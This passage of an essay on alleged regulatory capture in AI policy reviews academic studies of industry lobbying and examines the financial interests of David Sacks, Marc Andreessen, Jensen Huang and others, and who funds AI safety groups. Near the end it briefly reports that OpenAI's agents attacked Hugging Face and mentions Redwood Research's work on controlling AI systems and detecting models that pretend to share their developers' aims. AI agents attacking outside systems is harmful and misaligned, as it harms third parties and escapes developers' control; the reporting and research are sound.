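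Two members of the team read each article independently. At first they agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35. In one case, one researcher classified a partnership between Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of the government, and the other did not. They settled such disagreements by discussion and dropped any instance on which they could not agree. This is a normal way to handle difficult material, but another team might well have counted more or fewer than 249 instances.

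Some of the definitions also include a judgement about the companies. "Playing victim" covers companies that complain of unfair rules, with no separate category for justified complaints. The researchers say they do not measure how much capture occurs, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their catalogue is useful for recognising tactics but cannot support that conclusion by itself.

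In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach found similar arguments in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She identified three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

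Leach shows how claims can lose their caveats as people repeat them. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also took the danger seriously and thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away, but he dismissed the most restrictive remedy, a pause in development, because he did not believe it would happen.

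It is harder to show that the senators got these beliefs from the industry. Leach quotes both Bill Dally of Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker saying that nobody could put the AI genie back in its bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker was not repeating Dally's testimony. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, counting ten of sixteen. But her list of 21 witnesses includes only eight whom she classifies purely as current industry representatives. She labels three others as partly industry, including the academics Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause, which makes him a poor representative of companies that wanted to continue.

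Leach reports no second coder, and in choosing her themes she drew on theories about how powerful groups shape what other people want. Her analysis is a plausible account of the arguments for light regulation, but it omits the most important request for strict regulation, Altman's call for a licensing agency at the first hearing. Critics cite that testimony more often than any other as an attempt to create an entry barrier.

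### Safety practices as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can also use their safety work to push for weaker rules. Both researchers were affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people can use software to avoid the burden of existing laws. They add that companies can use technical methods to influence future laws.

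A company might promise to add certain protections if its model reaches a given level of capability. The promise makes the company look responsible and presents its staff as the experts on what counts as dangerous. When lawmakers propose a binding rule, the company can reply that its own system already works and that the science is too young for a law. Yew and Judge quote Dario Amodei's comment on SB 1047 that the "nascency" of AI testing was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also called such tests "nascent" in 2023. Yew and Judge compare the tactic to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

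Yew and Judge think companies can talk about safety to prevent regulation, which is nearly the reverse of David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic does so to obtain it. Amodei's later requests for mandatory testing count against their theory, at least as an account of what Anthropic wants now. California's SB 53 is harder to interpret, because some companies had already voluntarily adopted the kind of safety framework it requires. Either the voluntary promises helped make a law possible, or the companies persuaded California to require only what they were already doing.

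Yew and Judge treat exemptions for open-source models as another way to weaken regulation. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it, though not systems in its high-risk category. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions throughout SB 1047. LeCun would call these exemptions a protection against capture, because they let small developers compete with closed laboratories. Whether an exemption counts as capture depends on whether weakening a safety rule matters more than lowering a barrier to entry, since the same clause can do both.

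Yew and Judge rely on public statements, legal texts and reasoning about incentives. They show how a company could use its safety work against regulation, but they do not measure how often this succeeds. They do not claim that safety tests are useless or that companies are necessarily insincere about them.

### Do companies overwhelm regulators with evidence?

Before an American agency adopts a new rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. Companies could exploit this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can produce or check, a tactic known as information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this tactic in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies.

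Tran and colleagues used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand. Among comments of equal length, those from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues concluded there was "little support" for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture.

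The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as the food industry has done in public health consultations. But 38 commenters produced 55% of the self-citations, and of those commenters, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

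A company could still influence an agency with a comment that cites nothing, for example by describing how its own model works. Tran and colleagues did not record what each comment asked for, so their results don't show whether businesses wanted weak rules or entry barriers. They also excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, and kept only proposals and requests that had led to a government response. They point out that the industry can also reach officials in other ways, including lobbying and congressional testimony. A company that can do so may not need to put its best evidence in a public comment.

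### Weak rules or barriers to entry?

Most of the evidence about the direction of industry influence concerns capture that leads to weak rules. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared this outcome, and the AI Accountability Lab, Leach, and Yew and Judge mainly describe arguments against binding rules. The evidence for capture that leads to rules that keep out competitors comes largely from a few remarks in the 2024 interviews.

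This imbalance arose partly because many companies were then resisting regulation, and partly because of when the researchers gathered their material. The hearings they studied ended in 2024 and the Lab's Reuters articles in March 2025, well before Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026. These studies therefore can't settle whether Anthropic's recent proposals would shut out competitors.

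Attempts to create an entry barrier are also harder to detect by coding what companies say. A company that wants weak rules will often complain openly about red tape, but one that wants a barrier would talk about public safety, just as a sincerely worried company would.

The main academic case for concern about captured safety rules is theoretical. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful established companies can exploit them for economic or political advantage, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. This argument deserves to be taken seriously because legislators can rarely check whether an expensive test is necessary, and experts able to judge often work for the companies. Opponents of a safety rule also risk looking reckless. But the same conditions could help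 a company obtain a weak rule, because legislators would find it just as hard to tell that a cheap test was inadequate.

### What would have happened without lobbying?

To show that lobbying changed a law, researchers need to estimate what lawmakers would have done without it. They can't simply compare bills that companies fought with bills they ignored, because companies choose which bills to fight.

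Suppose companies lobby only against bills that have a good chance of passing. They oppose 100 such bills, of which 60 would pass without lobbying but only 40 do. They ignore another 100 bills that have little support, and ten of those pass. The bills they opposed are four times as likely to pass, so a simple comparison would suggest that lobbying helped them, even though it stopped 20 of them.

Counting attempts at influence is not enough either, because a count does not show which attempts succeeded. Some of the world's richest companies reportedly lobbied for a ban on state AI laws, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) reports that the proposal fell after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. She did not want to block state laws before Congress had passed protections for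 children and for privacy online.

Officials may refer to public comments without being influenced by them. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The agencies seemed to mention comments partly to protect their rules in court. Tran and colleagues also review research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so the evidence from American regulation in general is mixed.

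Researchers could learn more by following individual clauses through successive drafts and comparing the changes with companies' letters and meetings. For example, they could trace SB 53's revenue threshold, which lawmakers raised to address opponents' concerns. This would not show that the change harmed the public, which Carpenter and Moss's test separately requires.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

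Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials depend less on companies for information. They suggest fully funding the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and finding independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. They also want more disclosure of lobbying, stricter limits on officials who leave for industry jobs, and earlier access to policymaking for groups outside the industry.

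Metcalf considers existing remedies insufficient, and some of Wei and colleagues' interviews support his doubts. Most of the experts they interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence, and many thought little could be done about officials' admiration for technology executives. Adding technical experts to government can also increase industry influence, because companies sometimes fund their posts. Public funding would remove the companies' direct influence over who fills these posts. The former congressional staffer thought that offices with more expertise were less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, which might prevent a badly designed law or help a company avoid a necessary one.

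The case for opening the process to more people is stronger, at least for public comments. Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society groups already supply more evidence than businesses do, though agencies still have to use it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that wider consultation could slow policymaking, a serious drawback if AI is advancing quickly. One of their European interviewees thought the most important time to involve outsiders was before anyone had drafted a law, because the first draft determines much of what follows.

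The AI Accountability Lab proposes more confrontational measures. It wants binding rules for contact between governments and companies. It also supports lawsuits, investigative journalism, independent audits and organised public pressure, which campaigners can use even when officials are unwilling to reform themselves. But public pressure for strict rules could also help a large company that wants to keep new competitors out, since it could support the campaign and then lobby over the details.

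Most of these remedies aim to reduce the industry's influence and do little to address how a rule's costs would fall on small firms. Lawmakers worried about entry barriers would also need to estimate those costs before passing a bill.

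## What do the accusers stand to gain?

Most of the prominent people who accuse Anthropic of wanting regulation for profit would probably lose money if strict regulation passed. Their motives are therefore open to the same suspicion as Dario Amodei's. A financial stake is more worrying if the public doesn't know about it or if its owner helps to make policy.

People know that Jensen Huang sells AI chips, so they can allow for his interest when he plays down the dangers of AI. They couldn't do that with a commentator who secretly owned shares in an AI company, and might take him for a neutral expert. Disclosure would solve most of that problem, but it helps less when the investor is also an official, because an official can change policy without persuading the public.

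This is why the main federal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of the criminal code, applies to officials and not to people who only argue. It bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. Rules for a single industry count as a particular matter, but broad policies that affect the whole economy usually do not.

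Prosecutors don't have to prove that the official made a bad decision. In *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.*, a 1961 case under an earlier version of the law, a banker had advised the government part-time on a power plant while working for a bank that was likely to help finance it. The Supreme Court ruled that the government was not bound by the contract, without finding that he had acted corruptly, because Congress had meant to remove the temptation. A private investor doesn't break such a law by calling fears of AI exaggerated, however much money is at stake.

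### David Sacks's investments

Sacks was advising the White House when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. In 2017 he had co-founded Craft Ventures, a firm that invests in young companies. When Trump chose him for the role in December 2024, his interests also included Elon Musk's xAI and Glue, an AI-powered office chat tool he had helped found, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

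On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation by five reporters into what David Sacks still owned. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* says the reporters found that Sacks and Craft had 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Those 449 included 438 software or hardware investments in companies that present themselves as AI businesses or have AI in their names. Nearly every startup now does this, so the count may overstate how much AI Craft owns. It also doesn't show what the stakes are worth, and 400 small ones could matter less to Sacks than a single large one.

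The Times alleged that Sacks had used his post to advance policies that could benefit these companies and his friends. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) lists the main examples: he had pushed to loosen limits on chip exports, worked on a large sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, and supported a cryptocurrency law that could benefit a company in his portfolio. The reporters also said that his post had raised the profile of his podcast, *All-In*.

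Some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Craft owns part of Anduril, a defence company that announced a $159 million Pentagon contract in September 2025 to design prototypes of AI-powered night vision goggles. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped to write, had encouraged the armed forces to use AI. But the plan had come out only two months before the announcement, and an Anduril spokesperson said the company was already talking to the Army when it was published. Craft might profit from the contract even if Sacks had nothing to do with it.

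A smaller example shows more clearly that his office had commercial value. In July 2025, Craft joined a $22 million funding round for Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Gizmodo reports that Vultron's press release described Craft as "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". Vultron evidently thought the connection would impress its customers, though this does not mean that Sacks did anything for the company.

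Sacks's campaign against state AI laws affects far more of his holdings. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that Sacks had helped shape, which told the Justice Department to challenge state laws that it considered too burdensome. States had passed more than 100 AI laws by then, most of them about deepfakes or disclosure, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Removing California's SB 53 would do little for a typical Craft company, which would be too small for the law's full duties to apply. The company might gain more from the removal of laws that apply to anyone who sells an AI product.

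### The ethics waivers

Sacks could keep his job at Craft because he was a "special government employee", a temporary status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. In September 2025 Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) asked him by letter whether he had exceeded the limit, and pointed out that only this status had allowed Craft to keep paying him.

Special government employees must still obey section 208, so Sacks needed waivers to work on policies that affected his investments. The first, dated 5 March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI, Crypto Czar* quotes the waiver as allowing him to work on "particular matters of general applicability", which means rules for the whole industry rather than a contract or lawsuit involving one company.

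The law allows such a waiver if the official's interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the work. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets, according to Warren's letter to the government's ethics office, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that most of that was in BitGo and Lightning Labs.

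If Sacks's investment assets were worth $2 billion, a common estimate of his net worth, 3.8% of them would be $76 million. Most people would find it hard to ignore that much money when giving advice, although a billionaire might not. Warren asked for the total value of his assets and for the release of his financial disclosure form. The waiver described his stake in outline, but the public could not see the form.

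A second White House memo, posted in June 2025, dealt with AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was apparently selling his interests in the companies that build the leading models or run the largest data centres, such as xAI and Meta. He kept his stakes in hundreds of smaller companies, so he still had a good deal to gain from policies that helped AI startups in general, though no longer much from helping a particular AI giant.

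Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that resembled "a presidential pardon in advance". She thought they lacked the objective analysis the law is supposed to require. Sacks replied on *All-In* that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict among his firm's investments.

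That reply overstates the office's role, at least for cryptocurrency. According to Warren's letter, the waiver records that the White House consulted the office but made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier. A waiver also allows an official to work on a matter despite a financial interest that might otherwise make the work illegal, so having one doesn't mean the official has no conflict.

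### Sacks's defence

Sacks also argued that public service had cost him money. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising technology investments. They included his stakes in xAI and the chip startup Groq, which later made a licensing deal with Nvidia. *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI* (Haider, 2026) reports that he missed out on large gains. This is good evidence that he did not take the job simply to get richer. It is less informative about the advice he gave afterwards, which could still increase the value of the investments he kept.

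Sacks's lawyers at the defamation firm Clare Locke told the Times that he had followed every step the ethics office required. They disputed the suggestion that he had worked on AI policy for a time without an ethics letter, and said some of the claims about his influence over government purchases were "completely made up". The Times stood by its reporting. Sacks said that whenever he disproved an accusation, the paper dropped it and moved on to another, but reporters are supposed to leave out claims they cannot confirm.

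Other defenders thought the conflict was worth accepting for the sake of expertise. In *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, Shontell (2025) recalls the 2018 Senate hearing at which an elderly senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money. She would rather have an experienced investor shape AI policy, though she also wants "radical transparency". Sacks told her that Washington has too many "Think Tank intellectuals" who don't understand how the technology industry works.

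The Axios reporter Dan Primack made a better point, quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts* (2025). He said that Sacks was promoting roughly the policies he had always believed in, and that almost any active venture capitalist would have investments affected by AI policy. If Sacks held these views before he had much to gain from them, the investments may not explain the views. The article answered that the government could have chosen someone other than a venture capitalist, hired a retired one, or asked Sacks to work full-time and sell all his investments.

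Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest opponents, was more concerned about Sacks's judgment than his conflicts of interest. He thought Sacks was indifferent to public safety, a criticism that would apply even if Sacks had no investments.

The Times investigation has the same weakness as Sacks's accusation against Anthropic. It shows that Sacks had an interest and took actions that could serve it, but not that the interest caused the actions. However, Sacks helped write government policy, while Anthropic had to ask lawmakers for what it wanted. Section 208 exists because that kind of power makes a conflict of interest dangerous even when nobody can prove a motive.

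### Sacks since March 2026

Sacks gave up his status as a special government employee in March 2026 but remained a partner at Craft, according to a wire report published by the radio station WDEZ. Trump made him co-chair of the president's science and technology council, which writes reports and recommendations. Craft sold its interest in BitGo the same year but still has investments in Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

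Sacks now has less formal power, but the practical change may be small. A senior adviser to Trump told Fox Business that Sacks would "always be his crypto and AI czar" (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*), and in September CBS News still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. Informal influence is harder for ethics law to control, because there may be no official decision in which he clearly took part.

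The council has many conflicts besides his. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) found that all of the first 13 members had a financial stake in AI. They include Huang and Marc Andreessen, so three of the best-known people to accuse AI companies of self-interest now advise the president together. None of the 13 came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Experts on an industry often make their living from it, so Congress included a separate waiver for advisory committee members in Section 208. The government can grant the waiver if its need for a member's services outweighs the potential conflict.

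### Marc Andreessen's firm

Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, manages more than $90 billion, and R&D World lists OpenAI, Mistral and xAI among the firm's investments. The firm discloses its investments publicly. Andreessen's financial interest is more complicated than his critics usually assume, because he owns part of the supposed cartel. If strict rules protected OpenAI from newcomers, a16z would gain on its OpenAI investment and lose on others.

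Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entry barrier added $10 billion to OpenAI's value and cut $2 billion from the combined value of the startups a16z has backed. If the firm owned 1% of OpenAI and 10% of the startups, it would gain $100 million and lose $200 million. If it owned 3% of OpenAI instead, it would come out $100 million ahead. An outsider who doesn't know the size of each stake can't tell whether the firm would gain or lose from the barrier.

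Lighter rules would probably help all these companies, so a16z has a much clearer interest in weak rules than in low entry barriers. Andreessen defends federal preemption on behalf of what he calls "Little Tech", arguing that 50 different sets of state laws would kill startups. But Michigan Public reports that OpenAI and Google had lobbied alongside a16z for months for the order against state laws. Two of the world's largest developers probably wouldn't have done so if they expected the order to expose them to ruinous competition from startups.

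### Jensen Huang and chip sales

Huang's company, Nvidia, had revenue of $216 billion in its last financial year, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI, according to R&D World. Few people have more to lose from a slowdown than Huang, whose fortune Bloomberg put at $137 billion in March 2026. If nearly all of that was in Nvidia shares, their 3.4% fall on the Monday after Amodei's September essay would have cost him more than $4.5 billion on paper.

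An entry barrier could hurt Nvidia too. A market with hundreds of AI developers suits a chip maker better than one with four or five, because a few giant customers can bargain harder or design their own chips, as Google does. But Huang's interests partly overlap with Anthropic's. The leading developers spend enormous sums on computing, and he would not want to drive them to another supplier. This may be one reason he tends to be more polite about them than Sacks is.

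Huang and Amodei disagree more sharply about chip exports. Amodei wants strict limits on sales to China. Huang lobbied against such limits for months, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues report. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. So Huang got the policy he wanted but has gained much less from it than his critics feared.

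Huang has long argued that selling chips abroad keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology, and that a ban would encourage China to make its own. The argument serves Nvidia's commercial interests, but China's government has been reluctant to let its companies buy the chips, which suggests that it sees dependence as a risk.

Huang's closeness to President Trump makes it harder to treat the Nvidia chief as an ordinary businessman with an obvious interest. Huang resigned on 12 November after a scandal involving a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and they did within two weeks. Democrats have promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia's leadership. Huang has no official power to approve chip sales, but Trump intervened to save his job and may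 also listen to him about export rules.

### Yann LeCun and rival developers

LeCun's employer, Meta, had a direct interest in his 2023 charge that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying to eliminate open models. Meta had released Llama 2 that July, and most businesses could use it for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, so its largest competitors could not freely use the model. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could afford to give models away, and cheap models made it harder for OpenAI and Google to dominate the market. Rules against open release would have blocked this strategy.

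LeCun's current interest is different. He left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works instead of learning mainly from text. His company will look like a better investment if people believe that language models are a dead end than if they accept Anthropic's view that such models may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity. But LeCun had argued for his approach for years before he started the company, so his belief seems to have come before his financial stake.

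Musk's record is a reason not to infer too much from an accuser's commercial stake. He owned a rival developer both when he sided with Sacks against Anthropic and when he later endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so his position changed while his interest as a competitor stayed much the same. Either position could be explained as selfish, since a rival might want to discredit Anthropic one year and slow it down the next, but a motive that fits both is little help in predicting which position he will take.

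Rivals could also gain from the accusation without any change in the law. When Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, they presumably bought AI from other companies. Sam Altman publicly praised Sacks's understanding of AI in December 2025, about seven weeks after Sacks attacked Anthropic, but his praise concerned the Times investigation. OpenAI would also have gained little by taking over Anthropic's federal contracts, because they made up so little of Anthropic's revenue.

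### When investors and the public want the same thing

The accusers' best defence is that their interests may coincide with the public's. Suppose an investor owns 10% of 400 startups that together spend $400 million a year on AI models. If competition between developers cuts prices by a quarter, the startups save $100 million a year, and the investor's share is $10 million. Everyone else who buys AI also pays less. A rule that drove low-priced developers out of business would hurt both this investor and the public, so Sacks or Andreessen could be right to oppose it even if they did so out of greed.

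The investor's interests diverge from the public's when an accident would hurt people who own no shares. Suppose a safety rule would cost the same startups $40 million a year but prevent accidents that would cost outsiders $100 million. The public as a whole would gain $60 million, while the investor would lose $4 million. An investor in that position has a reason to oppose a worthwhile rule, and can accurately describe the $40 million as a burden on small companies.

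An accuser's financial stake does not make an argument about entry barriers wrong either. Whether Sacks was right that Anthropic's draft bill would burden startups depends on whether the bill exempts smaller companies, not on the shares he owned.

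## Who pays the groups that warn about AI?

Most groups that campaign about AI risk sell nothing and are funded by donations, so their critics look to the donors for a commercial motive. OpenAI suspected Elon Musk of funding them, and David Sacks blames a circle of rich believers. Others point out that some of the largest donors own shares in Anthropic, which could give the groups a financial interest in the company even if none of their staff owns shares.

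### OpenAI's subpoenas

One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's door with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin is the Encode lawyer who later criticized Anthropic's draft bill in detail. OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). In an account reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin wrote that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a bill then before California's legislature.

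On 19 August a man with similar papers came to the home of Tyler Johnston. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, describes him as the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Johnston said OpenAI asked about every former employee and congressional office he had spoken to. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI.

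OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk, who was suing it over its change from a charity into a business. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI wanted documents about Musk and Meta, apparently because it suspected that its rivals were behind its critics. According to The Decoder, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that having a sheriff serve a subpoena was standard procedure.

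Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, so it was reasonable to ask whether he paid for its work. That doesn't explain why OpenAI needed everything Calvin had written about a state bill. A request for Encode's dealings with Musk would have covered any messages showing that Musk directed the lobbying.

Calvin said that Musk had no involvement with Encode and that the documents OpenAI wanted did not exist. Johnston said he had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had publicly called OpenAI saintly compared with Musk's xAI. OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk or Meta paid either group. The lawsuit could not settle whether they had, because it was about OpenAI's obligations, not its critics' finances. A subpoena can hurt a small group even if it produces no evidence, whether or not the company intends that. Johnston said insurers had refused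 to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She calculates that a few donors linked to effective altruism have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce that risk, and she considers Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor.

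Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that the money comes from few people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money given away by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its published grants for AI safety came to roughly $400 million in 2025, perhaps 70% of what the main funders in the field gave. A fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $35 million.

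But much of this money pays for research, which is hard to call propaganda. Coefficient's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research, for example, paid for work on controlling AI systems and detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate.

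Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is poor. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. If the donors had created the public's fears, the public would probably worry about the same things they do.

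Donors may have more influence over the people who advise lawmakers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards remote catastrophes and licensing rules that suited the leading developers. Offices that cannot afford a technical adviser gain a useful one, but the donor has helped decide who gives the advice. To show that the funding influenced a law, critics would have to find a provision that a fellow changed and establish whether a publicly paid adviser would have done the same.

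The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has a similar arrangement with newsrooms. For up to two years, it pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at outlets that have included Bloomberg, TIME and The Guardian, according to *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary in The Dossier. Much of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy and names Coefficient as its primary funder.

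### Who owns Anthropic shares?

Two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of having built a "regulatory capture machine" (Bass, 2026). He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares finance the foundations that support both Tarbell and METR, which Amodei wants as an outside inspector. In his view, a rise in Anthropic's value means more money for alarming articles and for people who want to regulate AI. Bass concluded that all of these groups need Anthropic to survive.

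Several donors do own Anthropic shares, or used to:

| Holder | How they got the shares | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Moskovitz invested in 2021 | Moved to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 |
| Tallinn | Led the 2021 round; invested about $60m in all | Still holds shares, worth about $15.6bn at the offering price |
| FTX | Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm led a 2022 round | Its bankruptcy estate sold shares for $884m to repay customers |
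| Anthropic's seven founders | Founded the company | Pledged to give away 80%, worth about $112bn at the offering price |

Forbes valued Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic at about $500 million in late 2025. Tuna said they had moved it so that any return would go to philanthropy, and to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. Moskovitz repeated in September that they would not benefit personally, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. That answers the suspicion that he is getting richer, but their foundation still has more to give when Anthropic does well.

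Bass put the stake at more than $7.7 billion. Forbes had estimated it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, and 0.8% of the company's $965 billion valuation in May is $7.7 billion, so his figure looks like an upper limit. He also said that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. The foundation's latest tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic, so outsiders can't easily check his claim.

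His claim that the groups need Anthropic to survive is harder to believe. When the stake was worth about $500 million, Forbes put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in the foundation. The couple had been paying for work on AI risk since before Anthropic existed.

METR's financial incentive to protect Anthropic also appears small. Suppose a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by 10%, and the foundation does hold $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares. The foundation would lose $770 million. If it gives away a tenth of its assets each year, it would give $77 million less a year. If 40% of that would have gone to AI safety, roughly Coefficient's proportion in 2025, the field would lose $31 million a year, or about $136,000 for each of the 226 grants Coefficient listed that year. METR, which has announced $71 million in new commitments in six months,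 could absorb such a loss, and a reputation for hiding bad results would probably cost it more.

Personal ties are a better reason for concern. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led the work on the version of Anthropic's safety policy that recommends outside reviewers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he wrote that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews.

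The nonprofits have different rules about such gifts. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It does accept free use of the companies' models for testing. Tarbell refuses donations from developers of frontier models and their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety had published no policy on gifts from those companies' staff. None of these rules would stop employees from giving to a large grantmaker, which could pass the money on.

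Most of that money hasn't arrived yet. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. A nonprofit that hopes to receive some of the money already has a reason to be polite to Anthropic. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects to work with some of these donors but told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

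Bass's post doesn't mention that Redwood had a conflict of interest when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Redwood depends on holders of Anthropic shares, and it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor. A harsh report could have helped Anthropic. OpenAI chose Redwood anyway, so it evidently didn't consider the conflict disqualifying.

Tallinn's case fits poorly with any theory that investors spread fear to raise the value of their shares. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and he was disappointed that Anthropic wouldn't sign it. A pause could have cost him a lot of money. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* reports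 that he has repeatedly acknowledged the contradiction in financing a technology he fears.

### Who helped Jacob Coxon?

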